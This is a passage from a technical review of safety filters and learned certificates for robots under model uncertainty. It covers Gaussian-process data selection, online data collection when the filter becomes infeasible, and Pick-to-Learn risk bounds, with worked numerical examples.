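which holds for every v from 0.32 upwards. Lemma 1 correctly predicts that such commands exist, since 0.5 is less than 1. But the motor's fastest reverse command is 0.2, so the filter is infeasible on the real robot. Lemma 1 ignores input limits.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. With an error bound of 1.2 on the motor strength, the condition fails at every α, although reverse commands between 0.63 and 1.19 would satisfy the filter. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the exact condition for the case without input limits.

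The published proof of Lemma 1 has a gap because it omits the covariance between the error in the drift and the error in the command's effect. This covariance is often negative. For example, if every sample was taken with a command of 1, the data determine only the sum Δ_f + Δ_g, so overestimating one term means underestimating the other.

The lemma's condition can hold even when the filter is infeasible. For example, let β = 1, b = 1 and a = −1, with variances of 1 for the drift and 1.21 for the command's effect, and a covariance of −0.8. At α = 1 the error bound is √0.61, or about 0.78, which is below 1, so the filter should be feasible according to the lemma. But the filter requires √(1 − 1.6u + 1.21u²) ≤ u − 1, and no u satisfies this. The lemma is correct if its inequality still holds as α grows without limit, and the selection method uses that limit.

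### Scoring samples and removing near-duplicates

For very large commands, the error bound per unit of command depends only on the uncertainty about the command's effect in the direction b. A subset of M samples reduces the variance in that direction by

F = kᵤᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kᵤ

Here K holds the kernel values between the selected samples, and kᵤ holds those between each sample and the direction b at the present state, using only the command part of the kernel. The ideal subset is the one with the largest F. Finding it is NP-hard, so Choi and colleagues approximate it with a score for each sample, the alignment score:

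nᵢ = |kᵘ((x, bᵀ), (xᵢ, uᵢ))| / √k((xᵢ, uᵢ), (xᵢ, uᵢ))

The superscript u marks the command part of the kernel. If the samples were uncorrelated and noise-free, F would be the sum of the squared scores, and the M highest-scoring samples would be the best choice.

For one motor, the score is |b·k_g(x, xᵢ)·uᵢ| divided by √(k_f(xᵢ, xᵢ) + uᵢ²k_g(xᵢ, xᵢ)). It is high if the sample was recorded near the current state and the command was large. Suppose both kernels equal 1 at the robot's position and b = −1. A sample from that position scores 0.67 if the command was 0.9 and only 0.10 if the command was 0.1. A sample recorded while the robot coasted at zero command scores 0, although it measures the drift directly.

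The method suits robots for which the effect of the command is the main unknown. If engineers know the motor strength exactly, as in the original track example, k_g is zero and every sample scores zero. The rule then cannot rank the samples, even though the filter may urgently need a better estimate of the drift.

The scores also take no account of overlap between samples. Consider three noise-free samples with alignments of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, where the variance in the direction b before any data is 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.3 with the third. For a pair with correlation ρ,

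F = (n₁² + n₂² − 2ρn₁n₂)/(1 − ρ²)

The two best-aligned samples give F = 0.81, hardly more than either gives alone. The first and third give 0.93.

The choice between the two pairs can determine whether the filter has an allowed command. The first pair reduces the standard deviation to 43 per cent of its original value, and the second reduces it to 27 per cent. If the error bound on the command's effect was originally three times the estimated effect, and the estimate stays the same, the bound falls to 1.29 times the estimate with the first pair and 0.80 times with the second. Only the second pair then meets the condition of Lemma 1.

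Noise can reverse the ranking. If the noise variance equals each sample's prior variance, the two near-duplicates give F = 0.54 and the more varied pair gives 0.52, because measuring nearly the same thing twice averages out some noise. Choi and colleagues confirm this tendency in an experiment with artificial noise, where the best subsets contained more correlation when the data were noisier.

Their Algorithm 1 handles overlap with a correlation threshold ε. Before the run, a computer marks every pair of samples whose correlation is at least ε. At each control step it then does the following:

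1. It estimates the direction b from the full dataset, or from the subset of the previous step if the full dataset is too large. The new subset cannot supply the estimate because it does not exist yet.
2. It scores all candidates and selects the one with the highest alignment.
3. It removes every candidate marked as correlated with the selected sample, and returns to step 2 until it has M samples.
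4. It computes the GP from these M samples and solves the cone program for the command.

In the example with three samples and ε = 0.95, the algorithm selects the first sample, removes the second and selects the third.

Selecting the data takes a number of operations proportional to NM, and inverting the small matrix takes M³, for a total of O(NM + M³) instead of O(N²). For 12,765 samples and M = 30, these formulas give about 410,000 operations instead of 163 million. The real reduction is smaller because the formulas omit constant factors and the time to solve the cone program.

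Choi and colleagues also considered adding samples one at a time, choosing each by its effect on F. This accounts for overlap directly, but the computation time grows with NM³, and they found it too slow to run online. Choosing the nearest neighbours of the current state and command has the same overlap problem as choosing the highest scores, and it is unclear how to measure distance when states and commands play different roles.

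### Results in simulation and on hardware

The first test is a toy system with two states and two commands, which the filter must steer to a target point. Choi and colleagues gave the filter 180 samples: 100 spread over a coarse grid and 80 in tight clusters. At one test state, the naive rule, which takes the highest-scoring samples, drew from the nearby cluster. Going from 5 to 20 samples barely reduced the error bound, and the filter remained infeasible. Algorithm 1 with ε = 0.95 took at most one sample per cluster, and the filter was feasible with both 10 and 20 samples.

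In full simulated runs with 20 samples per step, naive selection often left the filter without an allowed command and failed to bring the system close to the target. A sparse GP, a standard approximation that summarises the data through a few "inducing points", failed in the same way when these points lay on a fixed grid. It succeeded when Algorithm 1 chose the points, which suggests that the grid caused the failure rather than the approximation method.

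The second test used a simulated walking robot, RABBIT, with five links, ten state variables and four motors. Its real mass and inertia were twice those in the model. The filter had to keep the robot on a stable gait, so the certificate was a Lyapunov function. The robot fell during its fourteenth walking step without learning, but completed all fifteen steps of the test with 30 samples selected at each control step. It also completed all fifteen with a controller that used the true dynamics.

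The third test used a real cart on a rail with a pendulum attached. The filter had to keep the cart within 0.35 metres of the centre while a separate controller swung the pendulum upright. The filter violated the safety condition in several trials when it used only the manufacturer's model. The researchers then recorded two sets of nine trajectories to build the dataset.

| System | Full dataset | Mean time per control step | Selected samples | Mean time per control step |
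|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (simulation) | 12,765 samples | 238.3 ms | 30 | 22.9 ms |
| Cart-pole (hardware) | 6,957 samples | 60.4 ms | 40 | 11.8 ms |

Both controllers had to finish within 25 milliseconds. On the cart-pole, using the full dataset took too long, and the delay prevented a proper swing-up. With 40 selected samples, the cart stayed within its limits in all ten runs, although ten runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. The pendulum ended balanced in six runs. In the other four, the filter prioritized keeping the cart within its limits, sometimes by making it drop the pendulum as it approached the end of the rail. The cart also stayed within its limits when a person pushed the pendulum.

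Although the walking robot's average time was below 25 milliseconds, the standard deviation was 4.4 milliseconds, so about a third of the control steps would have exceeded 25 milliseconds if the times were roughly normally distributed. On the cart-pole, the standard deviation was only 0.75 milliseconds, which leaves ample time.

These tests show that a small subset can be enough, but they are weaker evidence that Algorithm 1 is the best way to choose it. Algorithm 1 was compared with the naive rule and the sparse GP only on the toy system, where both failed and where the clusters make overlap especially harmful. On the walking robot and the cart-pole, it was compared with the full dataset and with controllers that did not learn. A random subset of 40 samples might also have kept the cart within its limits.

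The hardware test also can't show whether the direction b helps, because the cart has only one motor. With a single command, b multiplies every alignment score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The algorithm selected samples with large voltages from similar states and removed near-duplicates. Only the two simulated systems with several commands test selection by direction.

### How much the theory supports

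Choi and colleagues justify the alignment scores with a lower bound on F. Their Theorem 1 states that if every pair of selected samples has a correlation below ε, and the noise is not too large, then

F ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε(M − 2)) · Σnᵢ²

The bound is useful when two samples are weakly correlated. In the earlier example, the first and third samples have a correlation of 0.3, so the factor is about 0.7 and the theorem guarantees F ≥ 0.82. The actual value of F is 0.93.

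With the settings for the toy system, ε = 0.95 and M = 20, the factor is about 0.003. Even if all 20 samples had a perfect alignment of 1, the theorem would guarantee only that they remove 5.5 per cent of the original variance. Without noise, any one of them would remove all of it. Raising the factor to one half with 20 samples would require a threshold of 0.05, but according to the paper, very small thresholds are impractical because they exclude nearly all the data.

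The algorithm does not always maximise this bound either. Suppose one sample has an alignment of 0.9 and two others have alignments of 0.85. The first has a correlation of 0.95 with each of the others, which have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. With ε = 0.95, the algorithm selects the first sample and removes the other two, although their squared alignments add up to 1.45, compared with 0.81 for the first. The choice is still good because, without noise, the first sample alone gives a higher F (0.81) than the other two together (0.78). The sum of squared alignments is a poor guide to F when samples are this strongly correlated, so the case for the algorithm at ε = 0.95 is mainly empirical.

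Engineers can check directly whether the selected samples are sufficient instead of relying on Theorem 1. Choi and colleagues suggest adding samples until the condition of Lemma 1 holds at the current state, rather than fixing M in advance, though they used fixed values in their experiments. Because of the input limits and the gap in the proof, it would be safer to solve the cone program with the real motor limits and add samples if it has no solution.

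If the filter still finds no solution, it falls back on a backup action, the command within the motor limits that violates the safety constraint least, which it finds by minimising βσ(x, u) − b(x)u. The guarantee does not cover that step. Choi and colleagues do not state how often the cart-pole used its backup action, so we cannot tell how much of the ten clean runs the guarantee covered and how much depended on the backup.

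Better data selection also cannot correct a wrong certificate. The researchers derived their certificate from the approximate model and assume it is valid. They consider this reasonable for some well-understood classes of system, because certificate functions tolerate some model error. On the cart-pole, the certificate limits the cart's speed as it approaches the end of the rail. If the real motor cannot brake as hard as this limit requires, the filter will eventually run out of allowed commands, even if the GP predicts the dynamics perfectly.

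### Whether the error bound survives the selection

The filter's guarantee requires the error bound to hold for the data subset the filter uses. In experiments, Choi and colleagues fitted the kernel settings to the data, then adjusted those settings and β by checking the error bound against the training data at δ = 0.01. This check tends to be optimistic because the GP has already used the same measurements.

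The theoretical alternative in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* is too large to be practical:

β = √(2η² + 300κ·ln³((N + 1)/δ))

where η limits the norm of the unknown function and κ is the largest amount of information that N + 1 samples can provide. With 6,957 samples and δ = 0.01, β would be about 850 even if κ were only 1.

Selection adds another difficulty because the direction b depends on the measured values, so noise can influence which samples the algorithm selects. Suppose a robot has two motors with the same true effect on h, the dataset contains one noisy sample for each, and the filter may use only one sample. The estimated direction leans towards the motor with the higher reading, and the algorithm selects that motor's sample. The chance that the selected reading lies above its 97.5th percentile is then 4.9 per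 cent instead of 2.5 per cent. Errors in this direction are dangerous because the filter overestimates the motor's effect.

The bias is probably smaller in a large dataset, where b averages over many measurements. It disappears for a robot with one motor if the kernel settings are fixed, because b then does not affect the ranking. But the filter still uses a different subset at each state, so a bound for one fixed subset does not automatically cover a whole run.

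A bound that holds for every possible subset at once would be far too wide. There are about 10¹⁰⁶ ways to choose 40 samples from 6,957. Dividing the accepted probability of failure among these subsets would raise the factor β of Fiedler and colleagues above 22, even if the noise setting matched the real noise.

*Gradient-based Sample Selection for Faster Bayesian Optimization* (2025) avoids part of this problem in a different application, the search for the best settings of a system. Its selection rule adds samples whose columns in the matrix (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ point in different directions. These columns do not depend on the measured values once the kernel settings are fixed. The paper's theory describes the prediction error that a fixed subset causes, but it does not prove that the selection rule keeps this error small.

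A bound that holds for every possible noise value would also survive selection. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume that no measurement error exceeds a known limit σᵥ and that the norm of the unknown function is at most B. They prove that

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − c*) + σᵥ·Σ|wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of measurement i in the GP's mean, and c* comes from a small optimisation over the data. No probability is involved, so the bound also holds for a subset that an algorithm chose after looking at the measurements. The set-membership method of the previous section tolerates selection for the same reason.

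For small subsets, the noise term is moderately larger than in the probabilistic version of the bound that Reed and colleagues derive. If 40 samples have equal weights that add up to 1, it is σᵥ, compared with 0.51σᵥ in the probabilistic version at δ = 0.01. With all 6,957 samples the gap would be much larger, since the probabilistic term would fall to 0.04σᵥ. Engineers still have to find a valid B, and the noise limit must include the error from numerical differentiation.

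The cheapest remedy may be to take only the uncertainty from the subset and keep the mean from the full dataset. Removing samples never reduces a GP's standard deviation when the kernel and noise settings are fixed, so

|μ_full − Δ| ≤ βσ_full ≤ βσ_subset

whenever the full-data bound holds. If that bound holds at all states at once, as the uniform bound of Lederer and colleagues does, it covers the whole run whatever subset the algorithm chooses at each step. The filter remains a cone program, and the full-data mean adds only about N operations per step. Engineers have to use the β that belongs to the full dataset and invert the large matrix once before the run, which may be impossible for very large datasets. Choi and colleagues instead take both the mean and the standard deviation from the subset, so their guarantee depends on an error bound that they have not shown to survive the selection.

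### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

Choi and colleagues published their work in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, according to the dblp bibliography page *Jason J. Choi*. Other researchers have since applied data selection at each time step to predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short time ahead. The controller in *Choose Wisely* (Näf, Moffat and colleagues, 2026) plans directly from recorded trajectories, without an explicit model. At each time step, it uses only the most relevant data to approximate the robot's nonlinear behaviour by a linear one, then plans within limits that the user sets. In simulations of a rocket landing, a robotic arm and a cart-pole, it outperformed both the standard method, which does not select data, and a version that uses a time window.

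Näf and colleagues measure relevance by the distance between trajectories or by their position on a learned surface. Neither measure includes a certificate condition, so the results support selecting data at each step in general but do not test the alignment score. *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025) comes closer to a task-specific criterion by selecting recorded trajectories with a datamodel, which predicts task performance from the list of data used.

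*Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) also tests a safety filter, one that updates the command 1,000 times a second in simulation. All three versions of the filter kept the safety constraints, but only the one that used the learned estimate with an adaptive error bound reached all its targets. Another version never stopped intervening, and performance suffered. A filter can satisfy every constraint in a test and still be too restrictive to be useful, so the number of runs that balanced the pendulum (six) matters as well as the number that stayed within the limits (ten).

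These methods can select only from data the robot has already recorded. If no subset lets the filter find an allowed command, the robot needs new measurements. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, 2022) presents a method that collects them before the robot loses its last safe direction.

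## Collecting new data when the filter has no safe action

If the filter finds no allowed command even with the full recording, selecting a subset won't help, because it cannot make the GP less uncertain than the full recording does. A few samples may still pass the filter's condition because they happen to give a more favourable mean, but that would only hide the shortage of data. The robot needs a new measurement and must move to take it. Published methods differ in when the robot starts measuring and whether the filter can certify the commands used to do so.

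### Measuring while a safe direction remains

Castañeda and colleagues take the measurement while the filter still has an allowed command. In their example, a car with adaptive cruise control mostly accelerates or holds its speed on an open road, so it records little data about braking. If the car doesn't need to brake until it is close behind another car, the filter may already have no allowed command. The method therefore checks at every step whether the data describe at least one safe direction of command well enough, even while the car ahead is far away.

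Let b again be the estimated effect of the commands on dh/dt, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors in that estimate. The method computes λ, the smallest eigenvalue of

β²Σ − bᵀb

If λ is negative, a large enough command in some direction satisfies the filter's condition. For a single motor, this test is the same as Lemma 1 of Choi and colleagues for large commands. With several motors it is more general, because Lemma 1 covers only the direction b. Suppose two motors have estimated effects of 1 and 0.5, with independent error bounds of 1.5 and 0.2. Along b, the error bound exceeds the benefit (1.50 against 1.25), so Lemma 1 is inconclusive. But λ is −0.36, and the corresponding direction relies mainly on the second motor, whose effect is known more precisely.

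At each control step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes λ at the current state from the data collected so far.
2. If λ is below a small negative threshold, the filter chooses the command as usual.
3. If λ has risen to the threshold, the robot instead applies a command in the safe direction and adds the result to the dataset.
4. At fixed intervals, it also adds a routine measurement of whatever command the filter chose.

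Routine measurements alone may never make λ negative. Suppose the drift and motor strength of the robot on the track are uncertain but the same everywhere. Before any data, the estimated motor strength is 1 with an error bound of 1.5, and the drift has an error bound of 1. β is 4, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the robot always commands 0.3, it measures only the sum of the drift and 0.3 times the motor strength. However long it records, the error bound on the motor strength stays above 1.36, so λ stays positive. After a long recording of this kind, a single measurement at a command of −0.5 lowers the bound to 0.92, which makes λ negative if the estimate is still 1.

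The proof that the filter stays feasible first notes that λ changes continuously with the state between measurements, so it must reach the negative threshold before it can reach zero. A safe direction still exists at the threshold, so the filter itself would accept the measuring command. The noise and the uncertain drift matter less as this command gets larger, so one measurement can reduce the uncertainty in that direction as far as necessary. The error bound covers all states, commands and dataset sizes at once, and the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Collecting data this way also avoids the bias that selection can cause, because the algorithm chooses each command before the noise in its measurement occurs.

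This argument relies on commands of any size, so motor limits weaken it on a real robot. If the fastest reverse command is −0.2, one measurement after the long recording leaves an error bound of 1.13, and the robot needs a second measurement. The paper also applies the argument to the routine measurements, but these need not involve a large command in the safe direction. If one of them lowers the estimated motor strength from 1 to 0.9 while the error bound stays at about 0.95, λ jumps from negative to positive without stopping at the threshold.

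The algorithm can start with an empty dataset, but it needs a good deal of other knowledge:

- The barrier function must be valid for the real robot.
- The approximate model, or a few samples near the starting point, must already make λ negative.
- The command must affect dh/dt directly at every state.
- The engineer must supply limits on the noise and on the norm of the unknown function.

The second requirement is hard to meet because the formula for β gives large values. If δ = 0.01 and κ, the largest possible information gain, is 1, then β is at least 211 after a single measurement. The standard deviation of the motor's effect would then have to be less than 0.5 per cent of the estimated effect.

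In the simulated test, the car starts at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a car travelling at 14 metres per second. It aims for 24 metres per second, but the filter must keep it at least 1.8 seconds' travel behind the other car. The true mass and rolling resistance differ from the model. A filter that relied on the model alone broke the distance limit. A learning filter with only routine measurements also broke it, because λ soon became positive and the filter had no allowed command when the car needed to brake. The full algorithm kept the required distance without prior data, but it occasionally braked on a clear road. With informative prior data, it needed no braking measurements. These runs illustrate the mechanism but do not establish a failure rate.

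The dataset grows with every measurement, and each update takes about N² operations for N samples. Castañeda and colleagues suggest a forgetting strategy if updates become too slow. The strategy would have to keep the braking samples, because λ could rise again without them.

### Exploring without a certified command

Some robots start with no certified command. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) let such a robot try commands that may be wrong, but have it measure often enough to find a safe one before it reaches the safety boundary. The method is named after bandit algorithms, which look for the best of many options by trying those that could still turn out to be best.

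For each command, the GP gives a lower and an upper bound on dh/dt. The filter accepts a command if the lower bound is at least −γh + m/2, where m is a safety reserve. When no command strictly satisfies this condition, the robot explores:

1. It picks the command with the highest upper bound, which would raise h fastest in the most favourable case.
2. It applies this command for a fixed sampling interval Δt.
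3. It adds the measured rate of change to the dataset, updates the GP and checks the filter again. If the filter is still infeasible, it repeats the procedure.

In this example, the robot on the track has the same noise, β and error bounds as before, but its estimated motor strength is 0, so the engineer does not know which way the motor pushes. Commands range from −1 to 1. The true motor strength is 1, the true drift is 0.1 and m is 0.2. At x = 0.5 the filter allows no command. Full forward and full reverse have the same upper bound. If the algorithm tries full forward, the robot drives towards the wall at 1.1 metres per second.

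If the measurement shows exactly this speed, the upper bound on dh/dt becomes 2.0 for full reverse and 0.03 for full forward. The robot now reverses at 0.9 metres per second, and the filter is feasible again after a second, equally exact measurement. At ten measurements per second, the robot is then at x = 0.52, but at two per second, the first command alone would have driven it into the wall.

Capone and colleagues replace the backup controller with several assumptions. At every state, some allowed command must achieve dh/dt ≥ −γh + m on the real robot, so a safe command always exists, although nobody knows which one it is. The engineer must also know the spread of the noise, a limit L_x on how fast the state can change, and a limit on the norm of the unknown functions. The robot must start far enough inside the safe set that γh is at least m.

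The safety theorem rests on two counts. While the filter is infeasible, the upper and lower bounds for the chosen command must lie at least m/2 apart, since otherwise the filter would already accept it. Each exploratory measurement therefore concerns a command with substantial uncertainty, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The filter is feasible throughout the safe set after N_max measurements if

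N_max > 32β²L_h²I / (m² ln(1 + 1/σₙ²))

Here L_h is the maximum steepness of h, and I is the largest information gain that N_max measurements can provide, added up over the state variables. The second count is the number of measurements that fit into the time the robot needs to cross the last strip before the boundary. The sampling interval must satisfy

Δt < m / (2γL_h L_x N_max)

The printed theorem reverses this inequality and omits the factor of 2, but its proof requires the version given here. If both conditions hold, the robot stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ and stops exploring after at most N_max measurements.

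These formulas are very cautious. For the robot on the track, with β kept at 4, they require about 51,000 measurements and a sampling interval below 2 microseconds, although a third measurement at full reverse would make the filter feasible even at the wall. The theorem therefore proves that a sufficient sampling rate exists, but engineers could rarely use it to set the rate.

A higher sampling rate can also make the measurements less accurate. The theorem assumes the noise is fixed, but a robot that calculates its speed from two position readings amplifies their errors more as the time between them shrinks. If each reading has an error of 0.1 millimetres, the speed error is about 0.014 metres per second at 100 readings a second and 14 metres per second at 100,000.

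The two main experiments were simulations that used this second rate, 2,500 times that of the filters of Choi and colleagues. In the first simulation, a car with the same distance rule as above had no prior model, only ten data points for fitting the kernel settings. It kept its distance for the full 100 seconds, and the filter became reliably feasible after about 6 seconds. In the second simulation, a drone's model did not include the effect of its commands. The filter recovered feasibility after about 2 seconds, and the drone then hovered for the rest of the 50-second run. The drone's thrust limit was about 1,500 times the acceleration of gravity, so this test provides little evidence about drones with realistic motors.

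Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting points and compared their rule with random exploratory commands. Their rule failed less often, but both failed at low sampling rates. The results support letting the barrier function direct the exploration and confirm that the method depends on fast sampling. They believe theirs is the first learning-based method to guarantee safety without a prior model or a backup controller. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) makes almost the same claim and opens in nearly the same words, so it is probably an earlier version.

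### Exploring until better knowledge would change little

A robot can also have a safe plan at all times and still lack the data to do its task well. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*. Their controller predicts the system with a recurrent neural network, whose hidden state carries information from one time step to the next. They assume the dynamics of the hidden state are known and learn only the last layer, which converts the hidden state into outputs such as a temperature. They use Bayesian linear regression to estimate these outputs and bound the error. The amount of computation depends on the size of the hidden state rather than the number of samples, so the controller need not store past data.

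At each decision, the controller computes two plans. The pessimistic plan keeps the whole error interval within the safety limits. It also ends in a terminal set, where a known command can keep the system safe indefinitely. The optimistic plan may assume any last layer that the data still allow, so its cost indicates how much better the controller might do with more knowledge. If the pessimistic plan costs more than the optimistic one by over

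ξ = 2LεH

the controller explores. L is the steepness of the cost, H is the number of steps in the plan and ε is the tolerated output error. An exploratory plan steers towards a state where the error bound is at least ε, but it obeys the same pessimistic limits and still takes the cost into account. Once the difference falls to ξ or less, the controller follows the pessimistic plan and stops exploring.

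The same idea applies to the robot on the track. In the first example, with an error bound of 0.2, the pessimistic speed limit was 0.2, and the optimistic one would be 0.6. Better data would change nothing if the task requires a speed of 0.15, but another measurement may be worth the effort if it requires 0.5.

Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller always has a feasible plan, the system stays within its limits and each exploration phase ends after a finite number of rounds. The planned cost is then within ξ of the best achievable under slightly tighter limits. Exploration can resume if a new task takes the system into unfamiliar conditions.

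The test used a simulated district heating network, not a robot. The controller took a measurement every five minutes and planned two hours ahead. Exploration ended at about 4 a.m. on the simulated day, and the outputs stayed within their limits. The learning controller's daily cost was €7,207.62, compared with €7,199.90 for a controller with full knowledge and €7,458.89 for a constant supply temperature, so it achieved 97 per cent of the possible saving. However, it used the hidden layers of the fully informed model, so the test does not show what happens if the hidden dynamics are wrong.

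### From the trigger to the next useful sample

| | Castañeda and colleagues | Capone and colleagues | Boca de Giuli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The last certified direction is close to failing | The filter has no strictly feasible command | Better knowledge could lower the cost by more than ξ |
| Knowledge at the start | Valid barrier function and one certified direction | Valid barrier function with reserve m, and a limit on the state's speed | Correct hidden dynamics and a safe terminal set |
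| Sampling speed | No minimum rate; the proof treats each measurement as immediate | Fast enough to restore feasibility before the boundary; 100,000 a second in the main tests | Every five minutes in the test |
| Command during measurement | Certified | Not certified | Certified |

All three methods also need valid limits on the noise and on the size of the unknown quantity. If these limits are wrong, a robot may never take a measurement it needs.

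The methods differ most in what happens between the loss of feasibility and the next useful sample. Castañeda and colleagues aim to prevent this interval. If λ still becomes positive, for instance because the control steps are too far apart, their algorithm continues to measure in the most promising direction, but the proof no longer covers the command. The method of Capone and colleagues allows the interval, and the robot can lose up to L_h L_x Δt of its remaining h with each sample. The controller of Boca de Giuli and colleagues can continue its previous plan to the terminal set, so it effectively has a backup action.

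A sample becomes useful only after the computer has updated the GP and solved the filter again. On Choi and colleagues' cart-pole, a control step with the full dataset took 60 milliseconds. At 1.1 metres per second, the robot on the track would travel 6.6 centimetres in that time. Δt therefore has to include computing time.

### Choosing between selection, collection, a smaller region and a stop

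These results suggest a sequence of steps for a filter that has no allowed command or is about to lose its last one. None of the papers tests the whole sequence.

1. **Select again.** Solve the filter with more of the stored data and the real motor limits. If an allowed command appears and the error bound is valid for the larger set, the earlier subset was too small. If the full dataset is too slow for the control loop, engineers can run this check along the planned path before the robot gets there.

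2. **Collect.** If a certified command still exists, use it to measure in the direction that the filter will need, as Castañeda and colleagues do. Without one, explore only if the robot can take enough measurements before it could reach the boundary at its highest possible speed. Limiting the commands slows the robot and leaves more time, but it may also remove the strong command needed to turn back.

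3. **Tighten the operating region.** Keep the robot where the data are good enough, before it enters a region where they are not. The smaller region needs its own certificate. On the track, suppose the worst-case drift is 0.3 everywhere and the fastest reverse command is −0.2. Drawing the line earlier does not help, because the filter cannot certify that the robot will hold any line. If the data limit the worst-case drift to 0.15 for all x below 0.4, the robot can safely hold a line there.

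4. **Stop.** If the remaining time is too short to collect data and no smaller region is certified, use a stopping action whose safety does not depend on the learned model. A zero command may not be enough. With a drift of 0.1, the robot on the track would still roll from x = 0.5 into the wall in five seconds. It needs a mechanical brake, and it must apply the brake while the distance left is greater than the stopping distance. A drone cannot simply switch off its motors, so its engineers have to provide a safe landing procedure before it explores.

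## Adding the samples on which a certificate fails

The filters in the last two sections rely on a certificate function that engineers assume is valid, and the data only describe how the robot moves. Engineers can also learn the certificate itself from data, for instance as a neural network, but its conditions may then fail at states that the training data missed. One remedy is to search for states where the conditions fail, add them to the training data and train again.

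### Training, searching and adding

The loop has three steps:

1. Train a candidate certificate on the current samples, with a loss that is positive wherever the candidate violates a condition.
2. Search for a state or trajectory that violates a condition.
3. Add this counterexample to the training data and return to step 1. If the search finds none, stop.

Suppose the drift on the track is 0.1 up to x = 0.8 and then rises steadily to 0.3 at the wall. The fastest reverse command is −0.2, and the first candidate is h = 1 − x. At the wall, the robot still moves forward at 0.1 metres per second in full reverse, so the condition fails there. The learner moves the line back by five centimetres after each counterexample. At 0.95 the drift is 0.25 and the condition fails again. At 0.9 the drift is 0.2, which full reverse exactly cancels, so no violation remains. Two samples near the wall were enough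 to correct the certificate, and adding thousands from the first half of the track would not have moved the line.

A search that finds no violation can mean two different things. A formal search works on a model of the robot and may use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution. The solver looks for a state in the region that violates the certificate. If it shows that no such state exists, it has proved that the certificate holds throughout the region.

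Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, call this family of methods counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. An early example is the neural Lyapunov control of Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), which uses a neural network as the Lyapunov function. Rickard and colleagues note that these methods learn from data but still need a model for the guarantee. If the real drift at x = 0.9 is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the proof for the track is correct, but the robot still crosses the line.

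A sampled search checks a finite number of states or trajectories, so it can find a violation but cannot rule one out. If the certificate fails on only one millimetre of a one-metre track, a search of 1,000 random positions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the failure.

Samples can support a proof if engineers also know how quickly the certificate's margin can change. They can then extend the proof to the states between grid points, as Lederer and colleagues do for their error bound. The one-centimetre grid on the track has only 101 points, but a grid with 101 points along each of 12 state variables would have about 10²⁴.

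Engineers can also learn little from counterexamples about how often the certificate fails, because the search deliberately looks for failures. Ten counterexamples may come from a common problem or from one rare situation that the search explored thoroughly. To estimate the failure rate, engineers need to know how the samples arose.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, combine the search for failures with a bound on the failure rate. Pick-to-Learn (P2L) is a loop around any existing learning algorithm. It starts with N samples drawn independently from the same distribution and an initial result, such as an untrained certificate. It then does the following:

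1. It tests the current result on all samples that it has not yet picked.
2. If the result handles all of them acceptably, it stops.
3. Otherwise it picks the sample that the result handles worst, adds it to the training set T, retrains on T and returns to step 1.

The engineer decides what counts as acceptable and how to rank the failures. For a controller, a failure might be a run that leaves the safe set, and the worst failure might be the run that goes furthest outside it.

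Suppose an engineer has measured the robot's stopping distance in 1,000 independent braking tests. The learning algorithm returns the longest distance in its training set, and the robot brakes that far from the wall. The initial distance is zero, which is too short for every test, so P2L picks the test with the longest distance, say 0.31 metres. The algorithm then returns 0.31 metres, which is enough for the other 999 tests, so P2L stops after one pick.

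The number of samples P2L picks can be used to bound the risk, which is the probability that the result fails on a new sample, because P2L has a property called preference. It would pick the same samples and return the same result if it ran on the picked samples alone, or on those plus any of the unpicked ones. A new sample on which the result fails would change the picks, because P2L would pick that sample too. The risk is therefore no higher than the probability that a new sample changes the picks. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) bounds this probability without any knowledge of the distribution that produced the data.

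With k picks, the theorem says that the risk is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset. For k < N, ε is the solution between 0 and 1 of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from N, and the sum runs from m = k to N − 1. If P2L picks every sample, the bound is 1 and says nothing. This form of the theorem comes from Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. The 2023 version has a slightly different equation and gives slightly higher values.

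With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the equation gives these bounds:

| Samples picked | Risk is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 14.4% |
| 200 | 25.7% |

For the braking tests, the engineer can therefore say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 1.2 per cent of new stops will need more than 0.31 metres. A calculation specific to the largest of 1,000 values gives a bound of 0.7 per cent, half a percentage point lower than the general theorem's.

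The unpicked samples work much like a test set. With 20 picks, 980 samples passed without influencing the result, but the formula has to allow for the many sets of 20 that P2L might have picked. The numerator of the equation counts these sets, and on its own would give a bound of 10.6 per cent. The denominator, which comes from preference, lowers the bound to 4.4 per cent.

An ordinary test set can still give a tighter bound. If the engineer trains on 800 samples and the result passes on all of the other 200, the risk is at most 3.4 per cent with the same confidence. P2L would need to finish with 13 picks or fewer to match that bound. The advantage of P2L is that all 1,000 samples can influence the result, which matters most when data are scarce.

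### Room for improvement in the bound

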